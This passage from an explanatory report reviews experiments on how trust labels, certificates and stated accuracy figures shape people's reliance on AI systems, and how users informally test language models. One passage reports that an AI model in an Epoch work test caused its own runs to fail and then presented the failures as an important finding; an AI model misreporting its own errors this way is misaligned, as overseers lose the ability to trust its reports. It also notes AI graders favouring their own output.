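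The amount of explanation might also account for some of the difference between the studies, as with unexplained web seals. De Almeida and colleagues explained at length what their label meant, and the Swiss participants answered questions about theirs before using it to judge a system. But none of the studies varied the length of the explanation separately from the label.

A single experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would measure people's trust in the described system and show them a label a week later. They would randomly vary whether the label's issuer was well known. One group would read the same explanation of the label but learn nothing about whether the system had it. Another would see an official-looking mark for something irrelevant, such as recyclable packaging. If the irrelevant mark raised trust as much as the certification label, people would be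 responding to the presence of a mark rather than to what it certifies.

### Ratings of systems that nobody used

The systems in these experiments, which included ones for diagnosis, hiring and song recommendation, were invented, and participants received no results from them. Because the systems had no error rate, no level of trust in them could be right or wrong. A rise in trust from 49 to 58 out of 100 may be an improvement if a system works well and a step towards overtrust if it doesn't. Like all scenario experiments, these studies measured how much people said they trusted a system, not how much they relied on it.

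Scharowski and colleagues defend the method by citing earlier work which proposed that people behave in scenario experiments as they do in real life. That work compared live encounters with robots to videos of them. People can judge a robot by watching a video of it, but a paragraph about MyJob gives them no example of its decisions to judge. Scenarios do prevent past experience of a particular product from influencing participants' answers. But this also makes a label more likely to have an effect, because participants have little other information. According to the trustworthiness assessment model, a label will matter less once people have more information, and the next step is to test whether its effect lasts after they have used the system.

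Most of the labels certified how a company behaves or handles data, rather than how often its system is right. The Digital Trust Label has a "reliability" category, whose requirements include keeping the service running. A participant judging the medical system could easily have taken "reliability" to mean that the system's diagnoses were correct. In Pfeuffer's earlier experiment, the label covered only data security and privacy, not whether the smart fridge would order the right groceries, yet trust in the fridge rose with the label's level.

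The results from de Almeida and colleagues show the same leap more directly. Of the seven requirements on their detailed label, technical robustness and safety is the most relevant to whether a system works well. The others cover areas such as privacy, fairness and accountability. Yet people who saw the label were more likely to agree that MyJob was competent. They may have assumed that a company careful enough to pass an audit would also build a good product. That is plausible, but the label did not certify it.

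These experiments suggest that a label for trustworthy AI could make the traveller with a nut allergy think better of a translation app's skill, even if no auditor had checked how it translates dishes. That would be a risky inference for her. Participants saw no stated accuracy alongside the label, so the experiments cannot show whether she would still be reassured if the app's description also said that it gets one dish in five wrong.

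## Experiments with use: labels and accuracy figures against experience

Suppose the app's description states that it gets one dish in five wrong, but the traveller uses it for a week without noticing a mistake. Her experience now conflicts with the description. Several research teams have deliberately created such conflicts by giving people a claim about a system and then letting them use it. Unlike scenario experiments, these studies can measure how much people rely on a system as well as how much they say they trust it.

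### Accuracy figures before and after feedback

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach asked people to predict the outcomes of forty real speed dates with help from a machine-learning model. For each date, participants read a profile of one dater, including the dater's ratings of their partner, and predicted whether the dater wanted a second meeting. They then saw the model's prediction and could change their answer. After twenty dates, a screen showed participants their own accuracy and the model's on those dates.

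The first of their three experiments had 1,994 participants, all US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The researchers told most of them that the model had been right about 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent of a large set of earlier daters, and gave the rest no figure. The claims were true because the team had built four models with those accuracies. The experiment used forty dates on which all four models made the same predictions, so participants saw the same advice, 80 per cent of it correct, whatever they had been told about its accuracy.

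Yin and colleagues measured reliance in two ways. Agreement is the share of a participant's final answers that matched the model's. Switching is the share of a participant's initial disagreements with the model in which they changed their answer. Switching is the better measure, because a participant can agree with the model without relying on it. At the end, participants also rated how much they had trusted the model before and after the feedback.

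Before the feedback, people followed a model more often if its stated accuracy was 90 or 95 per cent than if it was 60 or 70 per cent or if they had no figure. There was hardly any clear difference between 60 and 70, or between either of them and no figure at all. After the feedback, the stated figure still had an effect, but a much smaller one:

| Measure | Variation explained by stated accuracy, before feedback | After feedback |
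|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Switching | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Declared trust | 4.9% | 0.8% |

Shares of variation are based on squared differences, so they make the drop look steeper than it was. Taking square roots corrects for this and shows that the feedback roughly halved the effect of the claim. The typical gap between the groups, relative to how much participants differed from one another, shrank by 52 to 60 per cent.

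It was reasonable for the accuracy claim to keep some of its effect, because it was based on a large set of earlier daters and the feedback covered only twenty dates. Someone who had read "95 per cent" and then saw the model score 80 per cent had grounds to expect it to do a little better next time.

The experiment may also understate the effect of experience. Participants saw one overall score and never learned which of the model's predictions were wrong. The "observed" accuracy was therefore a second figure from the researchers, though it described dates the participants had worked on themselves. A traveller who catches her app translating "cashew" as "chestnut" sees the error itself, and may react more strongly than she would to a score.

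Some participants were paid a bonus of 10 cents for every correct final answer, up to $4, on top of a $1.50 fee. The bonus had no detectable effect on how much they followed the model, which suggests that the results weren't just due to carelessness. Yin and colleagues caution that much higher stakes, such as a doctor's life-or-death decision, might still have an effect.

### When the claim and the experience disagree

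An observed accuracy of 80 per cent is fairly close to a stated accuracy of 70 or 90 per cent. Yin and colleagues tested larger gaps in a second experiment with 757 people. They stated an accuracy of 60 or 90 per cent, and the model then got either 55 or 100 per cent of the first twenty dates right. When the model got all twenty right, people who had been told 90 per cent still followit more after the feedback than people who had been told 60 per cent, but when it got only 55 per cent right, the stated accuracy no longer had a detectable effect.

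The third experiment complicates this. Its 1,042 participants were told that the model was 50 or 90 per cent accurate, and saw it get 55, 80 or 100 per cent of the first twenty dates right. Everyone then saw the same predictions for the last twenty dates, so the researchers could compare people with different experiences of the model. People followed the model more when they had seen it be more accurate, whichever figure they had read. But the stated figure still mattered at every level of observed accuracy, even 55 per cent.

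Yin and colleagues suspect that the second experiment missed a small effect, which was easier to detect in the third because the gap between stated accuracies of 50 and 90 per cent is wider than between 60 and 90. People might also respond more strongly to the difference between 60 and 50 per cent than to other ten-point differences, because a model that is right half the time on yes-or-no questions is no better than a coin toss.

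Yin and colleagues also looked at how each person's trust changed after the feedback. The changes were consistent with people comparing the model's score with their own and trusting it more if it had scored higher, except when the model had done much worse than its stated accuracy. Expectation-violation theory predicts such an exception, but the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers offer the idea as a conjecture.

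*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) used the same task with 1,224 participants and added a confidence score to each prediction, a computed estimate of the chance that the prediction is correct. The model's stated accuracy was 60 or 90 per cent, and it got 55 or 95 per cent of the first twenty dates right. Participants also estimated how likely each prediction was to be correct, so the researchers could compare people's beliefs about the advice with how they used it.

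Changes in people's belief that a prediction was correct did not match changes in their reliance on the model. Among people whose model later scored 55 per cent, high confidence scores raised the estimated chance that a prediction was correct by 7.2 percentage points, but had no reliable effect on switching or declared trust. The higher stated accuracy, which was 30 points above the lower one, raised the estimate by only 2.7 points but raised switching by 5.5 points. After the feedback, accuracy, especially observed accuracy, affected both reliance and declared trust more than the confidence scores did.

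The accuracy figure influenced what participants did more than the confidence scores did, although participants' stated beliefs suggested the opposite. A study that asked only about beliefs would therefore have reached the wrong conclusion, and scenario experiments on labels have the same weakness.

These results don't show whether the extra reliance helped people, which depends on whether they or the model were better at the task. In the first half of Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, people's first answers were right 54 per cent of the time and the model was right 55 per cent of the time, so copying the model would have gained them almost nothing. In the second half, people's first answers were right 63 per cent of the time and the model was right 80 per cent of the time, so copying it throughout would have gained them about 17 percentage points. An inflated accuracy figure can therefore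 help people who would otherwise reject good advice, and even an accurate figure can do harm if it leads a skilled user to defer to a weaker system.

### Telling people that a system is bad

A bad accuracy figure may be more useful to readers than the good ones providers like to publish. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* with transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American television game show from the 1950s in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Participants read five transcripts, tried to pick the honest contestant in each, and earned money for correct answers. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

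Participants then saw an AI adviser's guess for each transcript and could keep their own answer or adopt the adviser's. The guesses came from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, which had picked the right contestant in 56 per cent of 132 transcripts. The researchers chose which transcripts to show so that a poor adviser was right about one in five, a mediocre adviser about two in five and a good adviser about three in five. Only some participants learned their adviser's accuracy.

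Participants relied on the good adviser to a similar extent whether or not they knew its accuracy, and it improved their answers by about as much in both cases. The mediocre adviser did not improve their answers in either case. When the poor adviser's accuracy was hidden, participants abandoned correct answers for its wrong advice and did worse than they had on their own. When they knew it was right only 20 per cent of the time, they relied on it less and no longer did worse than on their own.

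Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked participants how good they expected the AI to be. People expected more than the poor and mediocre advisers delivered, and this gap accounted for their excessive reliance. The good adviser matched their expectations, so learning its accuracy changed little.

People who are given no accuracy figure assume one, which helps to explain why a stated accuracy of 60 or 70 per cent made little difference in the speed-dating results compared with no figure. A published figure changes people's behaviour if it is far from what they had assumed, as 20 per cent was for the lie detector and 95 per cent may have been for the dating model.

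The lie-detection experiment was a favourable test of disclosure in one respect, because the 20 per cent figure described exactly the five transcripts the participant was reading. An ordinary accuracy figure describes an earlier test on other cases, and users have to guess how well it applies to their own.

Before they saw any advice, participants who had the poor adviser did worse than chance on their transcripts, while the others did better on theirs. The transcripts that GPT-4 got wrong seem to have misled people too. If this is common, users will have the most trouble spotting errors in the cases an AI system gets wrong, and a warning about its accuracy will help them more than their own vigilance.

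A performance label can warn users that a system is often wrong, which a certification label cannot do. Few providers would voluntarily print a figure like "right 20 per cent of the time", so someone would have to require it.

### A certificate before and after use

In one experiment, participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestation. Some had a certified system and others an uncertified one, and the system was either reliable or unreliable. Wischnewski, Scharmann, Ridder and Krämer published the study in the proceedings of a 2026 computing conference, according to *Dr. Magdalena Wischnewski*, RC Trust's profile of the lead researcher. OwnYourAI, a consultancy that sells help with certification, summarises the results in *Certified But Imperfect*. Several of the findings are awkward for its business, so the summary is a fair guide to the direction of the effects, though not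 to their size.

Before using the system, participants trusted it more and were less vigilant about errors if it was certified. The rise in trust agrees with the scenario experiments in which labels worked, but not with the earlier study in which Wischnewski and colleagues found no general effect of seals.

Once participants had used the system, its reliability became the strongest influence on both their trust and their vigilance, and the certificate no longer directly affected either, as the trustworthiness assessment model would predict. The accuracy figures in the speed-dating experiments kept more of their influence. This may be because a figure such as 90 per cent remains evidence about the next case even after a few errors, while a certificate adds little to what a user has just seen. But the tasks also differed, and nobody has yet compared the two kinds of label in the same experiment.

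A certificate lowers people's vigilance most before their first use, which is a problem because that is when they know least about the system. If the first mistakes do little harm, people soon learn from experience to be more careful. But for the traveller with a nut allergy, one wrong translation at her first meal could put her in hospital.

### How a label could improve reliance on an unreliable system

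Certification improved appropriate reliance, especially when the system was unreliable. This is the most surprising result, because a label that made people less watchful would seem likely to reduce appropriate reliance. The choice of measure partly explains it. OwnYourAI describes the gain as an increase in relative AI reliance. Researchers usually calculate this by taking the cases in which a person's first answer is wrong and the system's advice is right, then finding the share in which the person switches to the advice.

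An unreliable system still gives some correct advice, but users who have seen it fail may reject its correct answers along with its wrong ones. A certificate could make them willing to consider its advice for longer, so that they accept more of the correct answers.

However, appropriate reliance also requires people to reject wrong advice, and relative AI reliance does not measure this. Suppose a user and an unreliable system disagree about 100 samples, each either infested or clean, so that one of them must be right each time. The system is right about 40 samples and the user about 60. Without a certificate, the user switches to the system's answer 30 per cent of the time when it is right and 30 per cent of the time when it is wrong. The table uses invented numbers to show two ways a certificate might change this.

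| | Correct advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 12 of 40 | 18 of 60 | −6 |
| Certificate makes the user switch more in general | 20 of 40 | 30 of 60 | −10 |
| Certificate makes the user accept more correct advice only | 20 of 40 | 18 of 60 | +2 |

A certificate can raise relative AI reliance from 30 to 50 per cent whether it makes users' final answers better or worse. To tell which has happened, researchers also need to measure how often people stick to a correct first answer when the system's advice is wrong. OwnYourAI mentions no improvement on that measure, so the safest reading is that the certificate helped people avoid dismissing good advice, but may or may not have helped them overall.

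Even the limited gain could be useful in some jobs. If a missed infestation does far more harm than a false alarm, a laboratory might want its staff to keep taking the system's warnings seriously after it has made a few mistakes. But this would be wasteful if each false warning led the laboratory to destroy a healthy batch.

### Do certified systems disappoint people more?

The experiment also tested expectation-violation theory. When a system performed badly, participants felt a larger gap between what they had expected and what they got if the system was certified. Larger gaps were associated with lower trust.

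This supports the theory's account of how disappointment works, but it does not quite confirm its strongest prediction, that users will trust a labelled system less than an unlabelled one after the same errors. OwnYourAI describes the loss of trust as an indirect effect, meaning that the certificate reduced trust by causing disappointment. A certificate can also raise trust in another way, for example if some users still respect the auditor. The two effects may cancel out, leaving overall trust about the same with or without the certificate.

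Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, studied disappointment with an algorithm that carried no label. They asked 218 German-speaking adults, two-fifths of whom had experience as recruiters, to judge how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants read each CV, saw the algorithm's suitability score from 0 to 100 per cent and gave their own rating. Three of the scores matched the average judgement of six graduate students in organisational psychology, and the other three were 40 per cent too low.

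| Average result | Accurate scores | Inaccurate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the score was unexpected (1 to 5) | 2.74 | 3.36 |
| Trust in the algorithm (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 2.53 |
| Distance between the participant's rating and the score (points out of 100) | 14.7 | 26.9 |

People noticed the bad scores and moved their ratings away from them. Hunsicker and colleagues estimated with a statistical model that violated expectations explained all of the effect on trust but only 5.3 of the 12.3 points, or about 43 per cent, of the effect on ratings. They suggest that the number itself acted as an anchor, so that a low score pulled down the final rating even when the participant found it odd.

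The result for trust warrants caution. Participants answered questions about their expectations and their trust one after the other, about the same score. Someone who thought the score was wrong would naturally answer both negatively, even if neither feeling caused the other. The researchers had also preregistered a different causal chain, with the algorithm's perceived competence in the middle, and moved expectation violation there while writing the paper.

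Hunsicker and colleagues did not measure participants' expectations beforehand or promise them an accurate algorithm. An "unexpected" score was probably one that differed from the participant's own reading of the CV. The study therefore supports the claim that surprising errors reduce trust, but not the claim that a label makes the same error more surprising. The experiment with certificates bears on that second claim.

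Half of the participants also saw a bar chart explaining each score, with bars for work experience, education, final grade, office software and English. When a score was too low, the bars were too low as well. In one chart, the English bar was too low for an applicant whose CV described her as fluent. Participants who saw the charts strayed less from the inaccurate scores than those who did not, even though such contradictions should have helped them catch the errors. The charts made participants feel they understood the algorithm better, but did not make them better at spotting its mistakes.

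Adding detail to a label may not make it safer. The longer of the two labels for MyJob also raised trust, although it gave no test results. Extra information can reassure people simply by being there, so designers need to test whether readers catch more errors with it than without it.

Users can also be lenient when they rate a system's overall accuracy. After each set of three applicants, participants rated how accurate the algorithm's outputs were. The average was 2.72 out of 5 for the accurate set and 2.51 for the inaccurate one, a small difference given that the inaccurate scores were wrong by 40 per cent. Participants had corrected individual scores by much more than these ratings would suggest. A company that surveyed its staff about a screening tool might therefore hear only mild complaints about a serious fault.

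### Which errors cost the most trust

People give some errors more weight than others, while an accuracy figure counts them all equally. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 images, each with an AI system's verdict. Participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children. In most groups the system made one mistake, always a false alarm about something harmless. The mistake was minor or severe, and it came first, last or at a random point in between. The other groups saw no mistake.

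Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after the last image. Trust averaged 3.27 in the low-severity groups and 3.03 in the high-severity groups. It was lowest, at 2.72, when the last image brought a severe mistake, compared with 3.35 for a minor mistake in the same place. One participant wrote that the system had made only one mistake, "but it was a really big one". All the systems that erred were equally accurate, at about 93 per cent, so accuracy cannot explain the differences in trust between them.

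It can be sensible to care about how severe errors are. If one translation app confuses parsley with coriander and another confuses almonds with beans, the traveller should prefer the first even if both are right about 93 dishes in 100. A performance label could serve her better by listing dangerous errors separately. She would also need to know whether the errors are false alarms or missed dangers. If an app wrongly warns of nuts, she misses a dish, but if it wrongly gives the all-clear, it could cause an allergic reaction. Freel and colleagues studied only false alarms, so their results cannot show how people respond to missed dangers.

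Giving an error more weight because it came last is harder to defend. The order of 14 unrelated images doesn't help a user predict how the system will do on the next one, unless the user suspects that the system is getting worse. Freel and colleagues attribute the effect to recency bias, the tendency to give recent events too much weight, and add that a late error leaves no time for trust to recover. Participants who saw the mistake first often described how their opinion recovered. The researchers did not ask again a day later, when the effect might have faded.

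The evidence on timing is weaker than the headline result suggests. The study spread 364 people over 16 conditions, so each condition had only about 23. Some of the apparent interaction between severity and timing was inevitable, because the severity of a mistake cannot affect people who saw none. When the researchers excluded those people, severity and timing each remained just significant (p = 0.043 and p = 0.047), but the interaction did not (p = 0.08).

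Freel and colleagues also found clear differences between conditions only in the military setting, where a severe final error lowered trust by about 0.7 to 0.9 points compared with no error or a minor one. In the social media setting, the differences were smaller and could be due to chance. This does not establish that the setting mattered, because the difference between the two settings would itself have to be significant, and the main analysis found no significant effect of setting.

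Earlier findings on the timing of errors also conflict. Schlicker and colleagues cite findings that early errors damage trust more than late ones, while Freel and colleagues review robot experiments, some of which found this and some the opposite. Both patterns may occur in real use. An early error can lead a user to give up on a system before later correct results restore trust, but participants can't give up early in an experiment that requires them to look at all 14 images.

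An early error in a labelled system would come while the label's promise is fresh in the user's mind, whereas a late error could be weighed against a run of good results. Expectation-violation theory would therefore predict that a label makes early errors more damaging. Researchers could test this by adding a certificate to half of the groups in Freel and colleagues' design. The existing results already give companies a reason to end demonstrations with a run of successes, and Freel and colleagues warn that this could be used to manipulate trust.

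### What short tasks leave out

In the experiments by Hunsicker, Freel and Rechkemmer and their respective colleagues, participants typically finished in less than twenty minutes but could still learn something about the system's errors. A feedback screen reported the errors, a CV contradicted the score, or the mistake was visible in the picture. Participants' experience could outweigh claims about the system because it came quickly and was easy to interpret. Many people who use AI at work can't learn about its errors as quickly or easily.

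Some failures are too rare for a user to encounter in a short period of use. Experimenters have to make errors common enough for participants to see one, which is why Freel and colleagues' system made a mistake in 14 images. An app that misses an allergen once in a thousand dishes would probably make no mistakes during a whole holiday. The traveller would then trust it more and be less vigilant, even though she had learned almost nothing about the one failure she fears.

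Other outcomes arrive late. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. A manager who hires someone because of a high score might need six months to find out whether the score was right. By then she has used the system for dozens of other decisions, she may have forgotten the score, and the provider may have replaced the model. Unlike the participants, she cannot adjust her trust after each case.

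Sometimes people never learn the right answer. If an algorithm scores a good applicant too low and the company rejects him, nobody there finds out how well he would have done. Hunsicker and colleagues designed their algorithm to give scores that were consistently too low. An employer would rarely discover this fault from results, because it would hire few of the people affected. Even the traveller's outcomes are ambiguous. If she eats the dish and feels fine, the app may have translated the menu correctly, or it may have missed the word for cashew when the kitchen had run out of cashews.

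When people don't learn whether a system was right, experimental results from before participants received feedback are a better guide than those from after it. Yin and colleagues' participants made their first twenty decisions without feedback, and the stated accuracy clearly affected how often they followed the model in those decisions. An employer or a patient may go years without such feedback. A label, even a wrong one, could then influence them for far longer than the experiments suggest.

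## How people test AI systems themselves, and what their tests can show

People can get feedback on a system sooner by giving it tasks whose answers they already know. The traveller can point her app at a menu in a language she reads well. A manager can run a screening tool on the CVs of people she hired two years ago, although she has no results for the applicants her company turned down. The head of the AI start-up preferred this kind of trial to a label. How much a trial reveals depends on how many tasks the tester tries, which ones she picks and whether she can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

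### How people try out language models

Heavy users of chatbots call informal trials of this kind "vibe-testing". *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) describes it as judging a model through direct interaction, using one's own prompts or tasks. In the paper's survey of 51 volunteers, 82 per cent said they had done this.

Respondents most often tried tasks from their own work and compared two models' answers side by side. Some also tested a model's writing style, gave it vague instructions, or ran the same prompt several times to see whether the answers stayed the same. Others kept a few favourite prompts to try on different models. When judging answers, 92 per cent of respondents considered correctness, 59 per cent clarity and 41 per cent fit with the way they worked.

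Most respondents (86 per cent) had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that researchers use to compare models. Respondents most often said that benchmarks don't measure how well a model fits a person's workflow and style. They also mentioned how models handle ambiguity, how stable and clear their answers are, and trust.

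Itzhak and colleagues note that these are largely the qualities people look for in their own tests. People may test for them because benchmarks leave them out, or respondents may simply have kept their answers consistent within one questionnaire. The survey did not examine whether testing led anyone to choose a better model.

The figures are weak evidence about ordinary users. The researchers recruited through social media posts aimed at technical people, and 92 per cent of respondents used AI tools every day. Only three respondents (6 per cent) were non-technical. Even if all three had tested models and were a random sample of non-technical users, the true share of non-technical users who test models could be as low as about 30 per cent. People who test models are probably more willing to answer a survey about testing them.

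### Two choices in every informal test

Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They used these and the survey to define vibe-testing more formally, as evaluation in which people adapt both what they ask and how they judge the answer.

The definition has seven "input dimensions", including the type of task, its complexity, how much the prompt leaves unstated and how strict its constraints are. The eleven "output dimensions" include correctness, clarity, tone, the mental effort an answer requires and how hard it is to get the model to do what the user intends. Two travellers could therefore test the same translation app and disagree without either being wrong, for example if one checks whether it names every allergen on a handwritten board and the other checks whether it shows which dishes on a printed menu are spicy.

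The researchers then automated the practice to see whether these choices change which model wins. They wrote descriptions of four imaginary programmers and had a language model rewrite standard coding problems as each programmer might phrase them. Two models answered each problem. If only one answer worked, that model won. Otherwise, AI judges chose between the answers according to what the imaginary user valued. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a weaker OpenAI model, on one of the two benchmarks.

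| Imaginary user | Original problem | Neutral rewording | Rewritten for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

GPT-5.1 tended to give short answers that went straight to the solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explained at length, like a tutor. GPT-5.1's short answers lost on the original problems because these did not mention that a beginner was asking. It did much better when the prompt reflected the beginner's needs. Testing a chatbot with a bare question therefore partly measures its default style. A tester who wants explanations should ask for them in the test, as she would in real use.

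The evidence for this switch is incomplete. Six graduate students checked a small sample of the comparisons and agreed with the AI judges 89 per cent of the time on the original problems. They agreed less often on the rewritten problems, where the check was inconclusive, so the switch may partly reflect the AI judges' own preferences. The experiment also covered only coding problems that a model answers in one turn, whereas people usually test a chatbot over a longer conversation.

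### A research group tests models on its own work

An organisation can run a more careful version of the same test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. In October 2026 it also reported how well models did its own staff's work. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about the same background information as a new employee and had one attempt at each task without human help.

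Epoch scored the results against the standards it applies to human work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write that a score of 100 per cent would mean Epoch could safely automate the task. The two highest-scoring systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 per cent.

A month later, Epoch tested newer versions and found a wider gap between them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two were roughly level at the top of the index, so someone choosing between them by the index alone would have expected little difference.

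Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmarks and real work diverge. Benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for a particular benchmark. Testers who keep their prompts private avoid the second problem, because developers cannot train on tasks they have never seen.

Combining many results into one number also hides differences, as it did with the compound grade on the Dortmund label. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* separated the index by subject. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 but trailed it in software engineering by 164 to 167, so a software company would have had reason to prefer Fable 5.1.

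Tests on real work can also produce different rankings. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks that specialist firms helped to write. Those tasks cover eleven fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance, while Epoch's tasks come from a small research organisation. Both results can be right for the work they cover, but neither replaces, for example, a translation agency's test on its own documents.

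Epoch's result also has a small-sample problem. In October, each model attempted each of the eleven tasks only once. If repeated attempts at the same task had a standard deviation of 15 points, the gap between two equally good models would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, and a gap of 17 would be unlikely to arise by luck. If the standard deviation for each task were 30 points, the standard deviation of the gap would be about 13, and a gap of 17 would be unremarkable. Running every task several times would show which assumption is closer to the truth.

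Hong and colleagues explain that a model can meet the easier standards and miss the difficult ones, so even the winner's score does not show what share of tasks it completed. They add that Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low in an experiment on other models, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

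A reader who knew little about such experiments could easily have believed that report. Mollick (2026), who used Fable 5.2 extensively before its launch, makes a similar point in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He writes that the model's remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. As models improve, people may therefore need to know more about a subject to test them on it.

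People can also save effort by having an AI model do the marking, but Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. The same bias could affect the automated coding comparisons, where GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B were among the judges of their own answers.

### What a handful of trials can show

Most people will try a system far fewer times than an organisation would. If a system is right 80 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, about 11 per cent of users who try it ten times would see no errors (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11).

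A longer run of successes lowers the highest failure rate a system could plausibly have, but never to zero. The table shows this rate for a system that passes every trial. A system that failed at the rate shown would have a one in twenty chance of a perfect record, and a system with a higher failure rate would have a smaller chance.

| Trials, all passed | Failure rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
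| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For thirty or more trials, dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. Thirty trials without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent. To show that her app misses fewer than one allergen in a thousand, the traveller would need to check about 3,000 dishes that contain allergens and find no misses, which would take almost three years of eating out three times a day.

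A small test can still be more useful than a label for some purposes. Suppose a user thinks a system is equally likely to be 98 or 80 per cent accurate. The better system would have an 82 per cent chance of passing all ten trials in a test, and the worse one an 11 per cent chance. A perfect score should therefore raise her confidence that she has the better system from 50 to 88 per cent. A label that better systems obtain three times as often as worse ones would raise it only to 75 per cent.

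A system that is right 99.9 per cent of the time and one that is right 98 per cent of the time will both usually pass a user's test. A perfect score therefore raises her confidence that she has the better system only from 50 to 55 per cent, although the worse one fails twenty times as often.

Side-by-side comparisons, one of the most popular methods in the survey, can also fail to identify the better model. If one model is right 90 per cent of the time, another is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, the better model will score higher on ten tasks only 62 per cent of the time. They will tie 21 per cent of the time, and the worse model will score higher 16 per cent of the time. Running one prompt ten times instead shows how consistently a model answers that prompt, but not how it handles the other nine tasks.

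### Combining a label with a test

A user who has both a stated accuracy and her own results does not have to choose between them. A simple method treats the label as if it were a number of earlier trials:

estimated accuracy = (w × s + k) ÷ (w + n)

Here s is the stated accuracy, w is the number of trials' weight she gives the label, and k is the number of correct answers in her own n trials. Suppose the stated accuracy is 90 per cent and 7 of her 10 trials give correct answers. If she gives the label the weight of 50 trials, it counts as 45 correct answers out of 50. Adding her own trials makes 52 out of 60, or 87 per cent. If she gives it the weight of 5 trials, the total is 11.5 out of 15, or 77 per cent.

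The weight a user gives a label should fall as the label's test data become less like her tasks. It should not simply equal the number of tests behind the label, because even 10,000 test pictures count for little if they are unlike her own.

One way to choose the weight is to estimate how far the app's accuracy on the traveller's tasks is likely to be from the stated figure. In the statistical model behind the formula, a weight of 50 corresponds to a typical difference of about 4 percentage points, and a weight of 5 to about 12. If the issuer tested the app on printed menus in standard Spanish and she will use it on printed menus in Madrid, 50 may be reasonable. If she will use it on handwritten boards in a Mexican village, 5 is probably a better choice.

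A system that is right 90 per cent of the time would get seven or fewer answers right out of ten only about 7 per cent of the time. Her score of seven is therefore a mild sign that the label does not fit her tasks, that the model has changed since it was tested, or that the stated figure was wrong. Any of these would be a reason to give the label less weight, as would doubts about the issuer's honesty.

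More trials make the choice of weight less important. If she ran 100 trials in total and saw 70 correct answers, a weight of 50 would give an estimate of 77 per cent and a weight of 5 would give 71. Her evidence also goes out of date when the provider updates the model, but she can rerun her saved prompts in an hour, while an issuer may need months to repeat an audit.

People do combine the two sources to some extent, since Yin and colleagues' participants still gave the stated accuracy some weight after seeing the model's score. But nobody would expect them to calculate the formula, which also assumes that they marked the answers correctly and picked typical tasks. Both assumptions are often wrong.

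### When testers overrate themselves

A tester without an answer key may mark a system against her own judgement and count every disagreement as the system's error. Suppose she is right about 70 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions, the system is right about 90 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right (63 per cent of the time) or both are wrong (3 per cent), so she would conclude that the system is right only 66 per cent of the time. She would give a system that is right 70 per cent of the time a score of 58 per cent. She would therefore underrate both systems and measure the 20-point gap between them as 8 points.

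People who are too sure of their own answers are more likely to disregard useful advice from an AI system. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied how people's opinion of their own skill affects their reliance on AI. In the experiment, 249 people answered multiple-choice questions in logical reasoning with advice from an AI system. Participants who overestimated their own performance relied on the system significantly less than others, and so missed some of the benefit of its advice. The researchers link this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of less competent people to overestimate their skill.

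The researchers did not assign people to overestimate themselves, so another trait, such as stubbornness, could explain both the inflated self-assessment and the reluctance to take advice. They did vary whether participants received a tutorial, which showed them the correct answers and explained their mistakes. The tutorial helped people judge their own performance more accurately.

Its effect on reliance depended on how people had first judged their own ability. Those who had overestimated themselves came to rely on the system more appropriately. Those who had underestimated themselves relied on it less appropriately afterwards and got significantly worse results. He and colleagues suggest that learning how good they were may have made these people feel superior to the AI. Across all participants, the improvement in reliance and performance was too small to distinguish from chance.

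People who test a system therefore need to know how well they do the task themselves, as well as how well the system does it. The manager with the old CVs could write down her own prediction for each person before looking at the tool's score, then compare both with what happened. She would learn how often she was right when she and the tool disagreed, which she needs to know to decide which prediction to follow.

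### Looking for errors and finding too many

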